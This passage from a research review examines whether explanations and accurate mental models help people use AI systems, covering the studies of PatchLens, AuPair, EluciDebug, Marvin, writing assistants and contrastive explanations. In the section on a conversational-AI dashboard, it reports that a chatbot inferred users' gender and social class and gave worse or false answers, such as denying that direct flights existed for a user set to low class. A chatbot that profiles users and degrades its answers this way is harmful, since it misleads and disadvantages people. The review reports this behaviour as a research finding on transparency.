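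The students expected the language model to work like a chatbot, which replies once, after the user has finished writing. The model in the workshop had not been trained as an assistant, and it predicted a next word at every position in the prompt. This confused the students so much that discussing it took up a good part of the session. The display was accurate, but it did not match what they thought they were looking at. When the researchers built PatchLens, they added an introduction that explains the difference. They based this feature on users' beliefs, although the tool's design had started from model internals.

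The researchers then compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular tool that teaches people about the components of a small language model. They randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to one of the tools, then gave them 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
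| Average number of correct answers | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Mental demand, median out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble with the controls | 35% | 10% |
| Mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background | 10% | 45% |

Transformer Explainer's users answered on average 1.22 more questions correctly than PatchLens's users, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 more to 0.34 fewer. The study therefore does not establish which tool teaches more, though it makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely. It cannot show that either tool taught people anything, because nobody took the test beforehand and every group used a tool. One question relied on the word "weights", which only Transformer Explainer's users had met. Without that question, the difference falls to 0.91.

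PatchLens users mostly had trouble with the presentation, while Transformer Explainer's users lacked vocabulary that a lesson could teach. PatchLens users were willing to write their own prompts, which is promising because people can learn more about a system by testing their own ideas. But the questions were about language models in general, and nobody had to predict what a model would do. The logit lens also has a limit that practice cannot remove, since a word that ranks highly in a middle layer may have no effect on the output.

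Evidence is mixed on whether lessons about language models help people use them. *PatchLens* cites a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of its correct ones. It also cites a 2026 study by Clerc and colleagues in which a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a language model's responses.

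### A chatbot's picture of its user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed users estimates of what a chatbot had inferred about their age, gender, education and social class. The estimates came from simple classifiers trained to read the activations of the chatbot, Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. A panel beside the conversation displayed the estimates and updated them after each message. Users could also change them, which altered the chatbot's activations and so its answers.

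The researchers checked that the estimates reflected information the chatbot used. They shifted its activations towards contrasting profiles, such as a man and a woman, and asked questions whose answers might depend on the profile. When they used the display's classifiers to shift the activations, another language model matched the answers to the right profiles 80% to 93% of the time. With separate classifiers trained for the controls, it did so 93% to 100% of the time. In one case, the chatbot had listed direct flights to Hawaii, but it said there were none after the researchers set the user's class to low.

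Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, the display for another, and the display with controls for the third. After six messages, the estimates of users' age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over the whole conversation, the estimates were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%).

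Some participants had not known that the chatbot inferred anything about them. Nearly half of all participants noticed biased answers. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his class to low, and got an eight-day plan. A woman found that she got better answers when the chatbot classified her as a man. Even a wrong estimate could be informative. When the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to a man, the display showed that it had classified him as a woman.

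These users had an easier task than the data scientists who used SHAP. The display used categories they already knew, and they could test what it meant by changing a setting and reading the new answer. Chen and colleagues started from the internals, but they picked these four attributes from everything the activations might contain because they matter in people's lives, for instance in decisions about jobs and loans.

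The study included no prediction test, so it does not show that users came to understand the chatbot better in general. Its questionnaire compared the ordinary window only with the version with both the display and the controls, so it cannot separate the benefit of seeing the estimates from the benefit of changing them. Ten participants also linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had profiled them. This could mislead them, since a chatbot that correctly estimates a user's age can still be wrong about the flights to Hawaii.

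## Whether a more accurate mental model helps users

A display or a lesson may give people more accurate beliefs about a system without helping them use it better. The best evidence on this concerns end users' need to correct a system and to know when to rely on it.

Many studies report that people with more accurate mental models of a system did better when using it. Their accurate beliefs may have helped them, but doing well may also have taught them about the system, or attentive people may be better at both understanding and using it. Researchers can separate these explanations through random assignment, but they can only assign lessons, displays or systems, which may not change people's beliefs as intended.

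### Steering a radio station

In the study of AuPair, the internet radio station, Kulesza and colleagues randomly gave 30 of 62 participants the longer lesson, which covered how the station works internally. The other 32 had only the basic tutorial. Everyone then used the station at home over five days. They could rate songs, say that a song was too mellow, or add rules such as "never play songs from the 1980s".

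| Comparison | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension after the longer and shorter lessons | Higher after the longer one, on the first and last days | Random assignment |
| Satisfaction with the playlists after each lesson | No significant difference | Random assignment |
| Improvement in comprehension, and feeling that adjustments were worth the effort | Improvement accounts for 7% of the variation | Correlation |
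| Improvement in comprehension, and satisfaction | 6%, just short of significance | Correlation |
| Final comprehension, and satisfaction | 2%, not significant | Correlation |

The lesson therefore improved understanding but did not clearly improve results. The link with satisfaction comes from a different comparison, between people whose comprehension scores rose during the five days and people whose scores stayed level or fell. A listener who went from −10 to 0 counts as greatly improved, though they still know less than one who stayed at 15.

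People might also have learned how the station worked by using it, rather than their understanding affecting how they used it. Kulesza and colleagues think this unlikely. Among people who had the longer lesson, those whose understanding improved most also tended to take more actions to adjust or inspect the station (a correlation of 0.39), while the others showed no such link (0.01). If use alone taught people, both groups should show the link. But in groups this small, two correlations would differ by that much about 13% of the time by chance.

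Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of control. AuPair had songs by about 5,300 artists, so a listener who steered it perfectly could still fail to get the music they wanted. One participant called the system excellent but complained about the selection.

People who took the longer lesson did not find the station more demanding to use, and 22 of the 30 ended the study more confident about using unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the other 32. Kulesza and colleagues found that 22 of 30 differed significantly from an even split, but a direct comparison of the two groups falls just short of significance.

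### More explanation, and more of the right kind

AuPair's users learned from a human teacher. Kulesza and colleagues also tested what people could learn from written explanations, using the other music recommender, which combined 100 decision trees. They randomly gave each of 17 people one of four versions of the explanations. Two were the versions described earlier (complete but unsound, and sound but incomplete), one was high in both soundness and completeness, and one was middling in both. Participants listened to up to eight songs and said why they thought the program had chosen each. The researchers subtracted the number of wrong statements from the number of right ones and converted the result to a score out of 10.

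Three of the four highest mental-model scores came from people who saw the fullest explanation, while most of those who saw the intermediate one scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanation to overwhelm people and the intermediate one to do best. The complete but unsound version produced the second-highest average score. Its readers thought it well worth the effort but trusted it least, and one could not understand why it kept mentioning only loudness. Readers of the sound but incomplete version had some of the worst mental models.

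Kulesza and colleagues suspect that the detailed trees distracted people from the overview of the whole process, because people who saw the trees consulted the overview about half as often. But one of the two groups that saw the trees had no overview, which alone could explain the difference.

Some of the added information had little effect. Only two participants mentioned the program's stated confidence in its choices. All of them had a full list of the information the program used, yet each at some point thought it used something that wasn't on the list, such as the singer's tone of voice. One participant read the list several times and then asked whether the program considered lyrics.

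These results are only suggestive, because there were four or five people per version. The study measured what people understood, but did not test whether they could then steer the recommender better. People with higher scores were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with its recommendations.

### Correcting the mail sorter

EluciDebug, the mail sorter, follows an approach that Kulesza and colleagues call explanatory debugging, in which the system explains each prediction and the user corrects the system by editing the explanation. The explanations should be sound and as complete as possible without overwhelming users. The system should never ignore a correction, and users should be able to see its effects at once and undo it.

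A bar chart shows how strongly each important word counts towards hockey or baseball. Users can add words, remove them, or drag a bar up or down. A grey background then marks the messages whose predicted topic has changed, and arrows show where the sorter's confidence has risen or fallen. Dragging a bar alters the sorter's arithmetic directly. The sorter estimates how common a word is in a folder as

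(p + number of times the word occurs) ÷ (sum of p for all words + total occurrences of all words)

Here p is the number of imaginary occurrences added for each word, normally 1, which keeps the estimate above zero. Suppose the sorter knows 100 words, and the hockey folder contains 300 occurrences of them, including three of "goalie". The estimate is (1 + 3) ÷ (100 + 300), or 1%. If the user drags the bar until p for "goalie" is 9, the estimate becomes 12 ÷ 408, or 2.9%. EluciDebug raises p again as more mail arrives, so that the correction keeps its effect.

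Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to make the sorter as accurate as they could. It started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty people used the full version. The other 37 saw no explanations and could correct the sorter only by putting messages in the right folders. The table measures accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect sorter. It combines precision (the share of messages sorted into a folder that belong there) with recall (the share of messages belonging in a folder that the sorter puts there):

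F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| | Full version | Sorting messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled by the user | 47 | 182 |
| Final F1 score | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Improvement in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| F1 score if the sorter used every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Mental model score, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with the full version made a better sorter, and each of their corrections improved it about twice as much. But the sorter began with only ten words. When Kulesza and colleagues later retrained it on every word in the labelled messages, the people who had only sorted messages got the better sorter, because they had labelled almost four times as many. Someone with plenty of mail and some patience can therefore get an accurate sorter without understanding it. The tools for adjusting words may even have distracted people from labelling, since three users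 of the full version labelled nothing.

People who used the full version scored 52% higher on a test of their mental models, which asked them to explain how the sorter would classify 12 short messages. Some answers depended on obvious words such as the name of the sport, some on words with no natural link to the topic, and some on folder sizes. Answers that depended on words with no natural link accounted for 4.0 of the 5.4 points between the groups. However, people who had used the full version had a chart of important words in front of them during the test, so they could look up some of the answers.

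On the questions about folder sizes, users of the full version scored 1.8 out of 8 and the others scored 0.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people in both groups got none of these questions right, even though the full version showed the folder sizes in a bar graph beside every message, with text explaining that they affected the prediction.

The experiment shows that the full version works as a whole. It cannot show how much the better mental models contributed, because the two groups also had different tools. A person in the comparison group who knew exactly how the sorter worked could still only move messages. Kulesza and colleagues found a modest correlation (0.28) between people's mental model scores and the accuracy of their sorters, but they calculated it across both groups. Since the full version raised both measures, this correlation would appear even if understanding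 made no difference within either group.

### Learning where a system fails

People deciding when to rely on a system need to know when it makes mistakes (its error boundary) more than how it works. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn this boundary, using a game in which an AI called Marvin classifies objects on an assembly line as defective or not. The right answers were random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 if it was wrong, or pay for a sure answer, for a net gain of zero.

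If the probability that Marvin is right is p, accepting earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

This is positive only when p is above 0.8. In a typical game Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even. A player who knew exactly where Marvin erred would accept only the 80% of answers that were correct and earn 3.2 cents per object on average.

Marvin might err on every small circle and nothing else. One player began by rejecting its answers on small red circles, lost money by accepting them on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour was irrelevant. Players earned less when Marvin erred on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it erred on one. They also earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more patterns to consider.

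The consistency of Marvin's errors also affected learning. When Marvin was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the suspect objects and right on all others, people still learned, but more slowly. When it was wrong on 85% of the suspect objects and also on 15% of the rest, they barely improved, and only about half of their choices were the best available. They also had less to gain in this case, because accepting an answer outside the suspect group was worth 20 × 0.85 − 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when all such answers were right.

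Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider a slightly less accurate system if its errors are easier to learn. Their results probably overstate how well people learn, because they discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude those who weren't trying. The game also guarantees that an accurate mental model helps, because players have no other way to earn money, whereas a doctor deciding whether to trust a system can also examine the patient.

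### When an update makes beliefs out of date

A mental model can also lose accuracy because the system changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the remaining errors are on elderly patients.

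Suppose there are 100 patients. The old version of the software made five errors, all on younger patients, whom the doctor assesses herself and always judges correctly, so she made no wrong decisions. The new version makes only two errors, but she accepts both and therefore makes two wrong decisions with the more accurate software.

The paper measures this kind of disruption with a compatibility score:

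compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

The score in the example is 93 ÷ 95, or 98%. It counts every new error equally, whether or not the error falls where the user has stopped checking, so a high score can make an update sound more harmless than it is.

An experiment with Marvin tested how updates affect users. After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the new error boundary lay inside the old one, so if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For others, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it had previously got right. The first kind of update improved players' scores. Players who got the second kind scored lower than those whose Marvin stayed at 80%, until they learned the new boundary.

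This is some of the clearest evidence that beliefs about a system affect results. Both updates were equally accurate and both boundaries involved three features, but only one update left it safe to act on the old beliefs. Those beliefs became inaccurate in both cases, but the harm an inaccurate belief does depends on the direction of the error. A player who still distrusted every blue square was now too cautious about the large ones, which only cost a possible 4 cents, whereas trusting Marvin when it was wrong cost 16.

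Developers cannot assume that ordinary training will produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained systems to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The later versions were more accurate but got only 40% to 76% of the earlier versions' correct cases right. A developer can add a penalty for new errors:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

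A larger λ makes the update more compatible. In the tests, increasing λ reduced accuracy only slightly up to a point, but substantially beyond it.

The alternative is to tell users what has changed. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes behaviour descriptions, which state how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. For example, a sentence warning the doctor about the software's performance on elderly patients would give her the belief her decisions depend on, without explaining how the software works.

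### Winners and first impressions

It can be hard to tell whether accurate beliefs about an AI lead to good results or follow from them. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) had 89 people guess words from one-word hints given by an AI called WordBot. The more successful players had more accurate beliefs about WordBot afterwards. The less successful players were more likely to think that it adjusted its hints to their wrong guesses, remembered earlier games and often gave opposites as hints. In fact, it rarely adjusted its hints and remembered nothing between games, and only 11% of its hints were opposites.

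These false beliefs could make a player lose, but a player who keeps losing might also try to explain confusing hints by concluding that WordBot uses opposites. Gero and colleagues asked about beliefs only after the games, so they cannot tell whether the false beliefs or the losses came first. People who played ten rounds had no more accurate beliefs than those who played five.

Knowing how WordBot was built might not have helped players either. It had access to a database with many facts about Paris, including the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". A player who knew about the database would have expected better hints.

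An accurate mental model can help users work around a tool's faults, as well as decide whether to accept its answers. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers planted faults in an AI that fought on the player's side. One version stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this could lure enemies out of that corner and keep using the AI. The paper reports that better mental models led to better teamwork, although skilful players may also have found the faults more quickly.

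Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, studied how first impressions of a system carry too much weight in later judgements. People who saw the system succeed early on tended to form a more accurate mental model of it, but also to rely on it too much. A designer who measured only the accuracy of their mental models would have missed the over-reliance.

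### Understanding a writing assistant

A similar split appeared with a language model. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a job cover letter in 20 minutes. A writing assistant suggested up to five ways to continue the text whenever they pressed a key, and they could type instructions to steer it. The researchers had altered the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammar mistake.

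Half of the participants, chosen at random, watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, for example that a language model produces a list of suggestions, which the program filters before showing any. The longer video was meant to give viewers a structural mental model as well as a functional one, and they did better on questions about how the assistant worked.

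Rismani and colleagues expected the people who saw the longer video to supervise the assistant more carefully, but their letters contained more errors for their length, by 0.67 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread). They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, edited them or gave instructions, and the researchers rated both groups' letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone. The longer-video group found the assistant easier to use, but this difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number of questions asked.

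One possible reason is that understanding the assistant made people trust it more. The explanation of filtering could have added to that trust if viewers thought filtering was a quality check. Neither video covered the extra step that inserted the mistakes people needed to watch for, though the longer one explained almost everything else better. People could also find a spelling mistake by reading the sentence, without knowing what caused it.

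These results don't establish that understanding does harm. English was the native language of 67% of the people who saw the shorter video but only 42% of those who saw the longer one. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained the faulty suggestions people accepted, but they don't report checking whether it explained the errors in the finished letters. The longer video may also have tired people. In a pilot with eight participants, the result was reversed, with mistakes in 11% of the suggestions accepted after the longer video and 22% after the shorter one. The experiment gives no evidence that a general account of how a language model works improves oversight, and only limited evidence that it makes oversight worse.

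Even Puppart and Aru's lesson on where ChatGPT fails did not improve oversight. Users cannot tell which answers to doubt just from a warning that a system sometimes errs. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared patterns of AI errors, though these patterns determine what a user could usefully learn.

### Why decisions may stay the same

Even a relevant belief can become more accurate without changing what anyone does. Under Marvin's payoffs, a player should accept an answer if its chance of being right is above 80%. Suppose Marvin is right about 85% of large circles. A player who thinks the figure is 99% already accepts its answers, so a lesson that corrects the belief to 85% removes an error of 14 points but earns the player nothing. Another player, who thinks the figure is 79%, is wrong by only six points but loses money by rejecting the answers, so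 a smaller correction would help this player more.

A test of understanding that gives every belief equal weight will therefore be a poor predictor of how well users make decisions. The useful beliefs are those that help users choose between actions, and there may be few of them. For example, the mail sorter's users could learn a lot about how it uses words and still be unable to explain why it misfiled a message if the cause was the message's size.

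People may also learn selectively. Bauer et al. (2023), in *The Impact of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Users' Information Processing*, report that explanations changed how much weight people gave to different pieces of information, but that confirmation bias affected these changes. People more readily adjusted their mental models in ways that fit their existing beliefs, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate. The changes also carried over to decisions in related areas. An explanation can therefore improve someone's understanding of a system while strengthening a mistaken belief about the task.

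### What an experiment has to vary

To find out whether a belief helps, researchers have to change that belief and keep everything else the same. With the mail sorter, they could give one group a short lesson on folder sizes and another an equally long lesson on something true but useless, such as where the sorter stores its data. Half of each group would only be able to move messages, while the other half could also change how much folder size counts.

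| | Can only move messages | Can also adjust the weight of folder size |
|---|---|---|
| Useless lesson | Neither the belief nor the tool | The tool alone |
| Lesson on folder sizes | The belief alone | The belief and the tool |

Comparing the rows would show what the belief adds, and comparing the columns would show what the tool adds. If the lesson helped only people who had the tool, designers would know that they need to provide both. EluciDebug's experiment compared roughly the top left of this table with the bottom right. The lessons need to be the same length because a longer lesson can tire or impress people, whatever it teaches.

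The researchers would then need a prediction test to show whether the lesson had changed the belief, and a measure of the finished sorter's accuracy to show whether the change was useful. In a study of reliance, they would have to count both the right answers that people rejected and the wrong ones they accepted, because otherwise a lesson that only made people suspicious would look like a success.

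Such experiments need more people than most of these studies had, because a lesson affects results less than it affects beliefs. AuPair's longer lesson raised comprehension by roughly 0.8 to 1 standard deviation. If each standard deviation of comprehension added 0.3 standard deviations of satisfaction, satisfaction would differ by about 0.3 standard deviations between the two groups. A common rule of thumb is that an experiment needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, which here means nearly 180 per group. AuPair's groups had 30 and 32, enough to detect a difference of about 0.7. The lesson may therefore have made listeners somewhat happier with their playlists, but by too little for a study of this size to detect reliably.

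## Whether fitting explanations to users' beliefs helps them

The argument for designing around users' mental models is that an explanation chosen to fit users' beliefs should work better than one chosen without regard to them. This is a stronger claim than that accurate mental models help people, and it could be false even if they do. Designers might guess users' beliefs wrongly, or a standard lesson or a full display of how the system works might correct the same mistakes without anyone studying the users.

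A direct test must compare two versions of a tool that differ only in whether they were designed around users' beliefs. With the mail sorter, one group might read an explanation of folder sizes, and another an equally long explanation of the words that most influenced the result. Few experiments come close to this design.

### Answering the choice a person was likely to make

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, came closest. They asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Natalie, for example, is a retired 62-year-old woman who gets little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. A simulated AI suggested Pilates for her.

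A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates, including its intensity, benefits and indoor setting. Participants given a contrastive explanation were told that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, and that it might build more muscle but Pilates does more for flexibility. This explanation left out anything the two exercises had in common.

To predict what people would choose, the researchers first collected 100 answers from 20 people who had no help. They used these to fit a formula that scores each exercise for each character:

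score = w · g

Here g lists how well the exercise matches the character's fitness, goals and preferences, and w is the weight that lay people give to each match. A second set of weights came from an expert's choices. The program predicted that a person would likely choose the exercise that scored highest under the lay weights, excluding the AI's suggestion. It then used the expert's weights to find where that exercise differed from the AI's suggestion, and GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences.

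The analysis covered 628 people. Each did five tasks alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, and then five more alone. The AI was right 71% of the time. The scores in the middle column below are adjusted for how well people did on the first five tasks.

| Help with the 14 middle tasks | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
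| Contrast with the likely human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the contrast with the likely choice learned significantly more than those who saw the one-sided explanation, but the difference was eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. Their decisions were no better while the AI was helping them (56% correct, against 58%), and they followed its wrong suggestions just as often. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

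The fitted explanation also differed from the one-sided one in form, since it was shorter and compared two options. The explanation that used a random exercise for the contrast had the same form but ignored what people were likely to think. The results suggest that the form added two points and the prediction of people's choices added six, though the six-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise from their list was usually a reasonable choice, which would make the difference smaller.

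A designer who starts from the system could instead contrast the AI's suggestion with its second choice, without studying any users. The experiment did not test this version, but Buçinca and colleagues did compare the two methods on simulated characters. The methods picked the same exercise 63% of the time, so studying users would have changed the explanation in only the other 37% of cases.

People who made their own choice and then read why the AI's suggestion was better learned about as much as people who read a comparison with the choice they were predicted to make, but those who chose first felt less competent and less free to decide. Comparisons with a predicted choice helped people more if they readily consider views that differ from their own. These people got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those less inclined to consider such views.

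The misconceptions in this experiment were about exercise, not the AI, so the equivalent for the mail sorter would be a lesson on baseball. The result supports fitting explanations to what people believe about a task, at least for learning tested immediately afterwards. It leaves open whether correcting their beliefs about a system works as well.

### Correcting a person's map

Chakraborti and colleagues studied explanations that address people's beliefs about a system's surroundings. In model reconciliation, a robot corrects a person's map just enough to make its own route look best. The researchers first tested whether people would explain a route this way themselves. Participants played the robot, saw both their own map and a teammate's, and marked corrections on the teammate's map for 12 routes.

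Twelve people were asked only to show that each route was possible and the best one, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten were also told to use as little information as they could, and they mostly marked the smallest sufficient set, as the theory prescribes. People can therefore give minimal explanations, but may not do so unless asked to be brief. Many participants also added written comments, and some compared the route's cost with that of the alternatives, a comparison the theory's explanations leave out.

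In a second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. After an explanation, people were usually right, whether the robot had given the smallest set of corrections, every difference, or only the corrections about its own route.

People can evidently use such explanations, but the study does not show that fitting them to the person helped. Everyone who asked about an unexpected route received corrections to their own map. Nobody was shown the robot's whole map instead, which might have worked just as well. The researchers also drew both the person's map and the robot's, so the robot never had to infer what anyone believed.

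When the route was already the best one on their own map, people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, though the theory says they should not have needed one. Asking took 5 points off their score, and a right answer earned 70 points more than a wrong one, so asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than 5 ÷ 70, or about 7 percentage points. Anyone who feared they had overlooked a shorter route therefore had good reason to ask. People may need help working out what follows from their own beliefs, even when those beliefs are correct.

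### Changing the behaviour instead

A robot can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what the person expects. In the same study, the robot's own best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Routes that were best on the person's map needed no corrections, but their cost was almost three times as high, at 16.

Fitting a system to users' expectations can have smaller drawbacks when those expectations concern how a conversation should go. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024), in *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, studied chatbots that answer questions about business travel. They asked 63 people what they expected of a chatbot. People disagreed about whether to type keywords or write as they would to a person, and about whether the chatbot would answer immediately or ask a series of questions first.

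Each person then used one of three chatbots, all based on the same tree of questions and answers. The first asked every question on the way to an answer. The second immediately matched the user's question to a single answer. The third inferred from the wording of the user's question how much to ask before answering.

| | Asked every question | Answered at once | Adapted to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
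| Successful conversations | 44% | 57% | 77% |
| Average number of turns | 13.3 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| Success when the answer depended on personal details | 23% | 25% | 58% |

Users' expectations were related to how well they did. For example, people who expected a longer exchange did worse with the chatbot that answered at once. But the adaptive chatbot also had an advantage unrelated to expectations. The one that answered at once could not ask how long a trip would last or where the user was going, so it was bound to do poorly on personal questions. A fairer comparison would have included a chatbot that asked a moderate number of questions regardless of what the user typed.

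Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. None of them explained how it worked, so the study supports designing a system's behaviour around users' expectations more than fitting explanations to those expectations.

### Tools that began with fieldwork

Design teams in workplaces seldom run experiments with several versions of a tool. In *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in Colorado who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The workers' county was introducing a system that used 461 features to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years.

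The researchers first watched the screeners work without the system. Teams spent five to ten minutes on each case, much of it weighing "risk factors" against "protective factors". When the teams later tried the score on past cases, they tended to ignore it if they disagreed with it. One team did not know enough about what the score meant to use it properly.

Zytek and colleagues then designed five displays and showed them to the screeners. One presented similar past cases, and the screeners objected that their profession discourages deciding a case by its resemblance to another. They preferred a feature attribution based on SHAP. The fieldwork did not change how SHAP calculated the contributions, but it changed how the tool presented them:

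- It labelled factors as "risk" or "protective", because a "positive" contribution raises the risk score, which is bad news for the child.
- It showed ten factors at first instead of more than 400.
- It replaced entries such as "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings".

The researchers made the last two changes after trials in which 13 screeners and 12 other people used the tool on up to seven cases each. The screeners found the feature attribution helpful in 92% of their case analyses, but a display for testing "what if" questions helpful in only 16%, although screeners had asked for this kind of information in the interviews. Teams that build whatever users request may end up with features that users rarely use.

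Fieldwork of this kind can show which terms confuse people, which displays fit into a short meeting, and which apparently useful ideas conflict with professional practice, but without a comparison tool it cannot show that the fitted display led to better decisions than an ordinary SHAP chart would have. The trials also used artificial data with no real outcomes, so there were no right answers to check the screeners' decisions against. Even the screeners' approval is hard to interpret, because their most common reason for trusting the system was that its score agreed with their own judgement.

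Familiar wording did not solve every problem either. In one case, the display listed missing birth dates for two parents as a protective factor, and a participant could not imagine how that protected a child. With a simpler label, the participant still would not have known why the system treated the missing dates as protective.

### Traits are not beliefs

The main evidence against personalised explanations comes from *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 149 people checked online comments that a classifier had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The interface, inspired by EluciDebug, highlighted the ten words that LIME scored as most important, and everyone saw the same explanations. The researchers then tested people's understanding with 12 questions and looked for links between that understanding and their age, gender, experience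 with AI and five personality traits.

Only age and openness to new ideas were related to understanding, and participants who were older or more open tended to score lower. Age and personality together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. On average, a 20-year difference in age corresponded to a difference of about one point out of 15. The result for openness may be unreliable, because the researchers' short personality test measures this trait less well than the others. The researchers conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that designers should pay more attention to larger groups such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators.

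These results cast doubt on tailoring explanations to personality. They are much weaker evidence about whether answering common misconceptions helps, because Nimmo and colleagues did not ask people beforehand what they believed about the classifier or give anyone an explanation fitted to them. Two people of the same age and personality can still disagree about whether the classifier judges words one at a time or in context. And if lay users are alike, they may make the same mistakes, so one well-chosen explanation could help many of them.

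Users' traits may matter more for how a tool delivers an explanation. *Toward Personalized XAI* studied a program that teaches students to solve logical puzzles and found that explanations made the program's hints less confusing for strong readers but more confusing for weak ones. In a later study, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) used the same program with students who scored low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of effortful thinking. Such students tend not to open explanations, though they could benefit from them.

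For 20 of these students, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and those who closed it within 27 seconds saw a message encouraging them to keep reading. The other 16 had to click to see an explanation, and only seven did. From a test before the lesson to one after it, the first group achieved 70% of the possible improvement and the second group achieved 20%.

That is a very large effect for such a small study, so the study needs repeating. The explanations themselves were the same for both groups, and the study included no students with the opposite traits, so it can't show whether they would have benefited just as much. There is some reason to think they would not have, because Bahel and colleagues report that highly conscientious students in the earlier study learned more from hints without explanations.

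### One person, a group or a common mistake

Designers can fit an explanation to each person, to a group, or to a misconception that many people share. These options differ in how much effort they take and how well experiments support them.

| Fitted to | What designers need | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| One person | An estimate of each user's beliefs, kept up to date | No clear gain from using a person's own choice instead of a predicted one |
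| A group | Fieldwork, and a way to tell who belongs to the group | Approval from child welfare screeners, and one small trial of delivery |
| A common misconception | One study of typical users | More learning than from a one-sided explanation, but no better decisions |

Answering a common misconception usually takes the least work. Buçinca and colleagues needed only 20 people to build their formula for predicting choices. In 69% of cases, it correctly identified which of two exercises a person preferred, compared with 50% for guessing. People mostly agreed about some characters and were divided about others. A shared explanation should work best where most people make the same mistake.

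A simple calculation shows when it is worth finding out what each person believes. Suppose that 60% of mail users overlook folder sizes, and that a note about them takes ten seconds to read. Showing everyone the note takes ten seconds per person. A five-second question that identifies the people who need it would bring the average to

5 + (0.6 × 10) = 11 seconds

Showing everyone the note is therefore quicker. But suppose there are five common misconceptions, each with its own ten-second note, and nobody holds more than one. Showing all five notes takes 50 seconds, while asking a question and then showing the right note takes at most 15. Fitting explanations to individuals makes most sense when people's mistakes vary widely and a quick question can identify which one each person is making.

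Fitting explanations to users' beliefs also makes more sense for a tool that people use often. Nimmo and colleagues note that building a profile of a user is worthwhile only if the later benefits outweigh the effort of supplying the information, and that lay people use few explanation systems repeatedly. A coding agent or a mail program might justify a profile, but a system that someone uses once, when applying for a loan, would not.

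### When software chooses the explanation

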